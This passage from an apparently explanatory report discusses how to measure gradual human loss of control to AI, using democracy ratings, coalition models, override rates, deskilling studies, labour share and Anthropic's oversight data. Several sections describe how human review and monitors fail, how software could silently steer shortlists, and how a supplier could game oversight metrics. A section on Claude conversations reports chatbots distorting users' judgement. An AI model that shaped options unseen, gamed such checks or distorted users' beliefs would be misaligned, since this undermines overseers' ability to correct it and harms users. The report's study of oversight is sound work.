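Weighting countries by population makes recent years look worse in both kinds of data, but it also means a few very large countries can have a large effect on the result. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* reports that 3.9 billion people lived in democracies in 2016 and 2.3 billion in 2024. India, with about 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that fall, because V-Dem no longer classifies it as a democracy.

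### Why ratings and counts can disagree

V-Dem usually asks five to ten experts about each country and year. On a typical question with a scale from 0 to 4, their answers differ from the average by almost a point. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher or more lenient than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng doubt this, because the press has written much more about democratic decline in recent years. If all the experts read the same alarming coverage, they may all become stricter together. In that case:

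change in average rating = real change + change in shared bias

Suppose a country's elections don't change, but every expert rates them 0.05 points lower each year. After ten years, the rating has fallen from 3 to 2.5. Comparing the experts with one another doesn't reveal the error, because their ratings have all fallen by the same amount.

Experts' standards could also loosen. Much as young fishers took a depleted sea to be normal, experts might get used to unfair elections and keep giving them a 3 as they got worse. The ratings would then not show the decline.

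Counts of objective facts have a different weakness, which is that they can miss subtle ways of staying in power. A leader may be able to win again by sending tax inspectors to a newspaper's owner instead of banning the opposition, and this changes none of the figures on parties or term limits. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have turned to subtler methods. But they argue that leaders use such methods to stay in power, so ruling parties should be losing less often, and they aren't.

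The argument about elections is good but not conclusive. Ruling parties also lose because they govern badly, as Little and Meng note, so unpopular governments might have lost even more often if they had competed fairly. The argument is weaker for civil liberties, which account for much of the decline in the ratings, because a government that harasses journalists does harm even if it then loses an election.

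*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, a reply by Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues, some of them from V-Dem, points out that any such project must balance covering the whole concept of democracy against the risk of bias. Whether democracy has declined therefore depends largely on what one counts as democracy. In *What We Do and Do Not Know About Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng answer that none of their critics disputes the finding on electoral competition. The two sides accept many of the same facts and disagree mainly about which aspects of democracy those facts don't cover.

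*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, connects the two kinds of data by estimating the expert score that a country's observable record would normally receive. If experts have become stricter, their ratings should fall below these estimates. But the ratings would also fall below them if leaders had switched to methods that don't show up in the observable facts, so a gap alone would not settle the dispute.

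If a benefits office asked its caseworkers every year how much influence they had over decisions, answers from different years might not be comparable, because the caseworkers' idea of "a lot" could change. One safeguard is to describe the same few invented offices in every survey and ask the caseworkers to rate how much influence staff have there too. If those ratings change, the caseworkers' standards have changed.

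### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators of people's influence over the economy, culture and politics. The table lists these indicators and the organisations likely to hold the figures.

| Area | What to track | Who would hold the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; spending by AI systems without supervision; how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people | Statistics offices for labour's share, and mostly companies for the rest |
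| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI creates; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how ideas spread as AI takes a larger part in discussion | Online platforms and AI companies |
| Politics | How complex laws are, as a sign of whether people can understand them; AI's role in courts, policymaking and propaganda; whether democratic procedures still influence outcomes | Parliaments for the text of laws, and courts, ministries and parties for the rest |

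Some of these measures are easy to obtain but hard to interpret. For example, anyone can measure how long and complex a law is, but tax law was hard to follow long before AI, and AI can help people understand a law as well as make it more complex.

The share of company decisions made by AI is closer to what people want to know, but it depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose software sets 9,990 prices for a retailer in a year, while the directors decide whether to close ten shops. The software makes 99.9 per cent of the decisions. If each price affects £1,000 of sales and each closure £5 million, its share is about 17 per cent by value. If only the closures count as major decisions, its share is zero. The retailer could also reduce the software's measured share at no cost by having a manager sign off the prices in batches.

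Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we lack external reference points for many of these systems. Thermometer makers can calibrate against melting ice and boiling water, but nobody knows of a society in which people have 70 per cent of the control they could have, so we can't calibrate a measure of control the same way. The indicators may still show whether human control is rising or falling relative to a fixed year, but not what level is dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people do what they want from AI that displaces their influence.

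An indicator must also specify whose control it measures. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can control a situation over which another has lost control, and that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. If software applies a director's policy to every case without exception, discretion shifts from the caseworkers to the director, which a single figure for "human control" would not show.

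### Counting decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take a more exact approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research institute RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. The main concept they take from it is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers who can settle an outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

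Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. A five-member council committee that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions, because there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. The next table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only |
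|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI systems on the committee, people still hold three of the five seats, but only one of the ten coalitions is all human. People can decide something without an AI system's vote only if all three of them agree.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems become members of the groups that decide. In a second route, human disenfranchisement, people drop out of those groups. If the council abolished two of its five seats, the minimal coalitions would shrink from three members to two, and there would be three such coalitions instead of ten. Their members would all still be human, so someone who looked only at the coalitions' composition would miss the change. The third route is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options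 that people choose from.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Social choice theorists call such a group an oligarchy, or a dictator if it has only one member. But a human jury that must reach a unanimous verdict also fits this description, because only the whole jury can decide. The end state therefore indicates a loss of human control only if the coalition excludes people or includes them in name only.

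Moon and Boudreaux say their metrics can detect acceleration, but the choice of metric affects where the change looks fastest. In the committee, the first AI seat removes six of the all-human coalitions, the second removes three and the third removes one. A chart of all-human coalitions alone would therefore make the third seat look like the smallest step, although it arguably matters most because it lets AI systems outvote the people for the first time.

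The counts can also understate AI's influence when AI systems agree with each other. Suppose the two AI seats run the same model and always vote together, while the three people each vote as if by coin toss. The AI pair loses only when all three people oppose it, so it is on the winning side 87.5 per cent of the time. Each person is on the winning side 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent if all five members voted independently.

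Now suppose the two AI systems follow the instructions of one committee member. That member effectively has three of the five votes and decides everything. This matches the model's end state, except that a person holds the power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that, on a larger scale, an obedient AI-run bureaucracy would similarly let leaders bypass the people who normally check their power. An analyst who sorts committee members only into people and AI would miss this person's control, so the records must also show who instructs each system.

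Data on a formal committee are easy to find because its rules and minutes show who can vote. Most AI systems, however, have no vote and instead advise someone who does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as the military, but an organisation could meet that minimum with people who approve whatever the software suggests.

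### Control of the agenda

Suppose software draws up the shortlist for a five-person committee choosing a site for a clinic. The possible sites are a canal bank, a bus depot and a school field. Two members prefer the canal, then the depot, then the field. Two others prefer the depot, then the field, then the canal. The fifth prefers the field, then the canal, then the depot.

The software shortlists two of the three sites. If it leaves out the field, the canal beats the depot by three votes to two. If it leaves out the canal, the depot beats the field by four to one. If it leaves out the depot, the field beats the canal by three to two. Although the minutes will record a free vote by five people, the software can make any of the sites win through its choice of shortlist.

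In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know which options the AI has left out. An override rate would not reveal it, since people can't reject advice they never received.

Coalitions can represent this kind of power only if the analyst treats the shortlist as part of the decision. For a choice between two listed sites, all ten minimal coalitions consist only of people. But for a particular site to be chosen from the full set, the software has to list it and three members have to vote for it. Each of the ten minimal coalitions then includes the software, so none is all human. The same committee can therefore score ten out of ten or zero, depending on where the analyst thinks the decision starts.

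Moon and Boudreaux therefore list agenda control as a separate route and recommend testing whether AI systems shape the options that reach people. Such a test would require someone to keep a record of the rejected options. For instance, the council could have a planner draw up a shortlist for a random sample of decisions without seeing the software's, then count how often the two differed. A supplier who wanted to pass could make the software list the expected sites but describe the unwanted ones badly, so the comparison would have to include the descriptions.

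Officials shaped the options put before politicians long before AI. The right baseline is therefore the shortlists that human planners used to write, and how easily a committee member could ask for another option, rather than a committee that sees everything.

A different measure includes missing options from the start. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain. For each possible goal, let C be the chance of attaining it, reduced if the person has to wait. Then:

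power = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Ignoring the reduction for waiting, someone who can bring about any one of eight outcomes with certainty has a power of 3. If software hides six of them and the person never learns that they exist, the chance of attaining those six falls to zero and the person's power drops to 1. Squaring C gives more weight to outcomes that the person can bring about reliably. A choice between two certain outcomes gives a power of 1, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, gives a power of 0.

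Heitzig and Potham combine many people's scores with a formula that gives the most weight to those with the least power. Unlike the coalition counts, the combined score would therefore change if a director gained power and everyone else lost it.

The measure is hard to use outside a simulation. Heitzig and Potham designed it as a goal for AI systems to pursue, and calculating it requires a model of how people behave and a list of everything they might want. The way the list is written affects the score, because splitting "build a clinic" into "build a small clinic" and "build a large clinic" can raise it without giving anyone more choice.

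Researchers can also apply social choice theory to the AI system itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats a deployed system as a rule that turns people's preferences into an outcome, and judges it by the criteria that theorists apply to voting rules. This suggests a practical check, which is to vary the preferences in a test and see whether the outcome changes too.

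### Override rates and other office records

Boudreaux suggests simpler indicators for everyday use: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI is allowed to handle. He stresses how these change over time rather than any single measurement. Employers and their software suppliers already log much of this information, though outsiders generally can't see it.

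A falling override rate can have opposite causes. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that staff catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that staff wrongly overrule. Then:

override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

The table applies this to a benefits office with 10,000 cases a year.

| | Wrong recommendations (e) | Errors caught (c) | Correct advice overruled (f) | Override rate | Errors that get through |
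|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 80% | 2% | 9.8% | 200 |
| Fifth year, if the software improves | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3.6% | 40 |
| Fifth year, if staff check less | 10% | 31% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 690 |

The override rate falls by the same amount in both versions of the fifth year, but 17 times as many errors get through in the version where staff check less. The manager could not tell from override rates alone which version is true, however much data they collected.

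The manager needs to know c, the share of errors that staff catch. The office could plant 100 wrong recommendations among the real ones and reverse any bad decision before it reached a claimant. Careful staff would catch about 80 of the 100 and careless staff about 31, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The result would be less reliable if staff knew when to expect the planted errors. The method also requires cases with a known right answer, which exist for benefit rules but not for choosing where to put a clinic.

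Another approach is to hide the software's advice from benefits office staff in a random tenth of cases and compare their decisions with those made in the other cases. This would show how much the advice changes decisions. If staff decided the same way without it, they would probably still be using their own judgement. If they decided differently, someone would have to check which decisions were better before concluding that the software had too much influence. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses the difficulties of trials that measure AI's effect on what people do.

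Staff could also write down their own decision before they see the recommendation. Boudreaux does something similar, setting out his own ideas before he consults an AI model because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. A record of staff's first decisions would show how often the software changed someone's mind and whether it did so mostly when the person had been wrong.

Override rates become less informative once anyone sets a target for them. If a ministry required staff to overrule at least 5 per cent of recommendations, staff could change trivial details to meet the target. The supplier could also lower the rate without improving the advice, for instance by letting staff accept a recommendation with one click but requiring a written explanation for every override.

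The average time people spend on a decision can also mislead. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer that goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it adopts AI, while its review team stays the same size. Suppose the team has 100 hours a week, which used to allow six minutes for each decision. Checking all 5,000 would leave 72 seconds for each. If the team checks only 500, it can spend 12 minutes on each, twice as long as before, but nobody reviews the other 4,500. The insurer should therefore divide the team's review time by the total number of decisions, including the unreviewed ones.

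This weakness affects current policy. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) notes that a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government, and questions whether a human reviewer keeps accountability intact. An agency that gave its reviewers 72 seconds a case could comply with a rule that required only human review.

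An AI system's authority is easier to document, because someone has to give the system permission to send a payment or close a case. An auditor could compare the system's current permissions and spending limit with last year's. But these records cover only formal authority, and they would stay the same if the staff who approve payments gradually stopped checking them.

### Testing whether people could take decisions back

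*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have now, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, from the probability that they will lose it permanently. For example, two offices could each let software make 90 per cent of their decisions, while only one still had staff who could do the work. People would currently have the same influence in both offices, but would find it much harder to regain control in the one without trained staff. The paper uses these quantities to clarify the question and doesn't estimate them from data.

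Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess directly whether they could restore human decision-making. To pass, an organisation would need to keep knowledge of how the institution works, a setting where people can discuss and decide, and people with the necessary expertise.

Boudreaux gives three reasons people might fail to take decisions back: the AI systems in charge might not return them, people might have lost the skills, and removing AI from many connected procedures might cost too much. The benefits office's yearly drill without software mainly tests skills. It would not show whether the council has the legal right to end the supplier's contract early, or whether the payment system still accepts decisions entered by hand. To find that out, the office would have to process some real cases from application to payment without the software.

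Managers could inflate the results by scheduling the drill for a quiet day or bringing in a retired caseworker. An inspector who chose the date and the staff could prevent this. A drill is still harder to fake than an override rate, because it directly tests whether the office can process the cases correctly.

An office could pass a test of working without AI every year and still be unable to cope if other offices stopped using AI at the same time. Suppose 20 offices each plan to hire ten temporary caseworkers from the same agency in an emergency, and the agency has 30. Any one office could carry out its plan alone, but together they would need 200 caseworkers.

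A shortage of this kind could develop because AI advice is good. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a community in which good decisions require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. When people learn for themselves, they also add to the shared knowledge. According to the Stone Center's summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), AI agents reduce people's incentive to learn, and so reduce what the community knows. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but with very accurate AI the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit, and there can be a tipping point.

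The result comes from a model, not from observations of real workplaces. But it suggests that a low override rate could reflect good advice and lost control at the same time. Staff may be right to follow excellent advice in every case, yet gradually lose the knowledge they would need to work without it because they follow it. The office therefore needs to test its staff's skills even when planted errors and outcome checks show that the software is performing well.

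Outsiders would need to be able to check these figures before relying on them, because the organisations that hold the data often benefit from appearing to be in control. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under a nuclear treaty distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. The inspectors measured the neutrons from the warheads, and other experts could verify the readings. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

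Checking an office is easier than checking the inside of an AI model, because an inspector with access can read the permissions, plant errors and watch a drill. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. An audit before a model's release could not show how caseworkers will behave after three years of using it, so someone would have to repeat the tests in the offices.

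## What do measurements of AI's influence show so far?

Nobody yet collects data on most of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues proposed. Existing data cover narrower things: what people let chatbots decide, how well doctors work without AI, how much of national income goes to employees, how much research one AI company hands to its own models, and how carefully people check what AI systems do. A data series meant to reveal a slow loss of control should have a baseline from before AI, come from someone with no stake in the result, and measure people's control rather than their use of AI. Most of the existing series fail at least one of these criteria.

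### Advice that could distort a person's judgement

The first large study of how a chatbot affects people's control over their own lives is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

- reality distortion, in which someone comes to hold false beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirms that the government is plotting against them;
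- value judgement distortion, in which someone leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether their partner is a bad person;
- action distortion, in which someone lets the chatbot make choices that depend on their own values, such as what to say when ending a relationship.

A transcript seldom shows what people really value or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for distortion, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. Occasionally asking an AI whether to send a message counts as mild potential for action distortion, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe.

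Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

The rate varies widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

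The researchers also found signs that some distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

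Claude did the rating. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could matter. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the figure for reality distortion. The rates could also be too low, because an initial screening step missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

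### A rise that could come from who gives feedback

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over that year, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it built up over several months, so the releases alone can't explain it. People also had more conversations about risky topics, but that doesn't fully explain the increase either, because the rate rose within those topics too.

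A change in who gives feedback could also have caused the rise. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 have potential for distortion and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the same 50 conversations are now out of 700, and their share rises from 5 to 7.1 per cent. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, so the rise is weak evidence that chatbots are distorting people's judgement more than before. Monthly random samples of all conversations would be much better evidence.

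The ratings are more informative than the trend. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was above average even when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them expressed regret.

A company that judged conversations by these ratings would therefore count many distorting ones as successes. The ratings fit Oberman's assumption that approval rises with reliance, but they don't confirm it. They concern distortion rather than reliance, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

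Misleading approval does more damage if companies train their models on it. Developers often train with a preference model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts that invited distorting answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and found that the ones the preference model scored highest were, on the whole, neither more nor less distorting than the rest.

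These measurements all concern individuals in single conversations, so they could miss people's loss of influence over their government. A person could get excellent advice from Claude every day even if their government no longer needed to listen to them.

### Doctors without the software

Sharma and colleagues count only some lost skills as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is probably no worse off. But a doctor who is supposed to catch software's mistakes needs to be able to do the work without it.

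The best evidence on whether doctors get worse at working alone after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on the question. In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software for spotting growths. They counted only examinations that doctors carried out without the software.

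Among 19 experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger. The link with AI remained after adjustment for other factors.

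This is a good indicator because it matters to patients and tests whether people can still do the job alone, like a benefits office's yearly drill without software. The study's design is weaker because the researchers did not assign doctors to the two conditions at random, so a change in the season or the kind of patients could explain part of the fall. The study also covered only two short periods, so it can't show whether the decline was gradual or whether it continued. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may just have got used to a screen that alerted them, in which case a few weeks without the software might restore their attention.

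Some evidence points in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but the study covered only six doctors. Beginners may learn from the software where to look, while experts, who already know, may start to look less carefully.

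A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, addresses the same question prospectively in doctors with different levels of experience. It measures the share of examinations in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 mm. This is less direct than the adenoma rate, but Norway's national registry already uses it to monitor quality. Such a registry can supply a pre-AI baseline even if nobody set it up for that purpose.

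### Employees' share of income

Labour's share of income has by far the longest record of any indicator on Kulveit and colleagues' list. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income (the total earned by workers, businesses and others) in the third quarter of 2026. The year was on course to be the first since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

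Most of the decline came before today's AI. The share peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970, and its fall sped up in the 2000s. Economists have blamed cheaper computing, imports, the growth of very large companies, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Since the share was already falling, another fall doesn't show that AI is responsible. To show that, an analyst would have to estimate how far the share would have fallen without AI.

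The fall in employees' share of income has been especially steep in the past several years, and AI could be contributing without replacing anyone. Suppose a shop chain and a technology company each earn 100. The chain pays its staff 70 and the technology company pays its staff 30, so employees get half of the total. If the technology company's income doubles and it still pays out 30 per cent, employees get 130 out of 300, or 43 per cent, even though neither company has dismissed anyone or cut anyone's pay.

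Profits seem to be shifting toward companies that employ relatively few people. Technology companies made about 30 per cent of the profits of the large firms in the S&P 500 index over the past year, compared with less than 20 per cent before the pandemic, and building AI accounts for much of their recent success. Google's parent company earned about six times as much as Walmart in 2025 with fewer than a tenth as many employees. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests that AI may also affect pay more directly, because it can do some of the tasks of highly paid people. A computer science graduate might still find a job, but at a lower salary than they had hoped for.

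Part of the decline comes from how statisticians classify income. Many partners in law firms and hedge funds now receive their earnings as a share of the profits, which official figures don't count as pay. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, thinks this explains some of the decline but that the main cause is workers' weak bargaining position.

Mixing two official series can also mislead readers. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) uses one from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which labour's share was about 65 per cent just after the Second World War, 54.1 per cent in the bureau's May 2026 release and 52.8 per cent in September. Comparing May's 54.1 per cent with the 49.6 per cent in the other series would suggest a sudden drop of 4.5 points, but much of that would come from switching series.

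Even a correct figure for employees' share of income is little help in judging whether people are losing control to AI. The rest of the income still goes to people, including shareholders and landlords, and many workers own stock through their pensions. A fall in employees' share therefore shows economic influence moving from people who work to people who own things. A steady share wouldn't be very reassuring either, because wages in Kulveit and colleagues' model rise before they collapse.

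### AI's part in AI research

Anthropic has started to publish figures on how much of its work it hands to AI. It estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (no human involved). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

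Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A newer model might rate the same work differently, much as experts who rate democracies may become stricter over the years. The comparison between February and August is valid only if both months were rated by the same standard. Anthropic could check this by asking people outside the company to rate a random sample of tasks without telling them which month each task came from.

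The steepness of the rise also depends on where the boundary between levels is set. Suppose "most of a task" means more than half, and AI did 45 per cent of every task in February and 55 per cent in August. The share of tasks that AI led would jump from zero to 100 per cent, although its share of the work had grown by only ten percentage points. Real tasks vary too much for a jump that large, but the same effect could exaggerate the rise from 1 to 26 per cent.

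Outside evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. At Anthropic's invitation, the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and quotes its view that AI research done by AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

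METR reached its conclusions independently, but Anthropic held the data and removed a lot from the published version of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the removed details could help others go faster. METR has been willing to criticise the company. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

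Few outsiders get even this much access. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

The 26 per cent figure measures how much work Anthropic delegates. By definition, a person supervises the work that Claude leads, but the figure doesn't measure how well. Some of the company's other figures relate more directly to control. In August, about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action in advance and blocked more than 20,000 decisions over the month, about one in 47,000.

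A second automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person. This could be a sensible use of people's time, or it could mean that nobody sees some serious problems. Anthropic could find out by having people read a random sample of the other flagged records.

### Approval as a habit

When a person does supervise an agent, much of the job can be approving its requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this work weakens the abilities it requires. In the short term, people who get many requests in a row stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. In the longer term, people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983 as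 an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when they have to step in.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make the problem worse. A tired person might approve a plan because its summary reads well. If the developer trains on that approval as a success, the system learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, and the next tired person checks even less. This loop is plausible, but the paper is a position paper with no new data. Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model is mild evidence against a strong version of the loop, at least for chatbots.

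The evidence for approval fatigue itself is better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex.

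Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Like the planted errors in the benefits office, the experiment measures how often people catch a bad recommendation.

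The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. Some of the fall during a session may also have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth request. But even early in a session, about five out of six testers let the dangerous command through.

Anthropic used these results to support a change in its product. Since August 2026, an automated check, rather than the user, has decided by default whether to allow each action in new sessions on most of its plans. In the experiment, the check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had missed. Anthropic had a reason to want this result, but the gap is so large that users are probably safer with the automated check than with requests they barely read. They are also less involved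 in what the agent does. The approval rate will become a less useful indicator, because it will cover only people who still choose to receive requests.

Experienced users were already approving less by hand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 to 9 per cent of steps. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. If so, experienced users exercise control differently but may not have less of it. People who keep using the tool for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

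Mitchell and colleagues suggest signs that could help settle such questions, including review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, and a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that collecting these data is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge staff. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that agents act, while search engines only return results for a person to assess.

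### Which series could reveal a slow loss of control

The table compares the main series on the three requirements.

| Series | Baseline from before AI | Independent of the AI company | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential distortion in Claude conversations | No, the trend data start in late 2024 | No | Risk to individuals' control over their own choices |
| Adenomas that doctors find without AI | Yes, but only three months | Yes | Ability to do the work without AI |
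| Employees' share of US income | Yes, since 1929 | Yes | Income, an indirect sign of economic influence |
| Research that Claude leads | No, the comparison starts in February 2026 | No | Use |
| Approval of agents' requests | No | No | Use, and possibly trust |
| Dangerous commands that people refuse | No | No, though an outside firm ran the test | Whether human checking works |

Starting late is less of a problem for measures of AI use, because their value before AI is known to be zero. For example, Claude led none of Anthropic's research before Claude existed. Measures of human control don't start from zero, so they need a baseline from before AI. To tell whether checking has got worse, a company needs to know how many errors engineers caught in one another's code before AI wrote it, and if it never tested this, it can't find out now.

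The colonoscopy study is the only one that meets all three requirements, and it covers 19 doctors over six months. It concerns control over a narrow task, and its result could partly reflect a change in the patients. The labour figures are much more extensive and come from public statisticians, but they don't distinguish influence lost to AI from influence lost to employers and shareholders.

The existing data show that AI is taking over more work, quickly in at least one company, and that people often fail to check it. They don't yet show whether people are becoming less able to steer or reverse what matters to them, because nobody has tracked that ability over several years. The planted-command experiment would be the easiest to extend for this purpose. An outside evaluator could repeat it every year with the same commands and similar testers, and add a comparison group who review a colleague's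 code instead of an agent's.

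## Does noticing lead to action?

Better records of who makes which decisions would change little if the people who read them didn't act on them. They might think the trend is mild, wait for someone else to object, or find that one more step is still worth taking.

### The same trend in two graphs

A graph of slowly rising temperatures can contain all the information a viewer needs and still make little impression. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people react more strongly to a record of a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a lake froze, than to such a graph.

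The researchers recruited 799 Americans online and analysed the answers of 766. Each person read about Townsville, a fictional town known for its cold winters and ice skating. About half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph of whether the town's lake had frozen completely each winter. The researchers made 18 pairs of graphs, and the two graphs in each pair showed equally strong trends.

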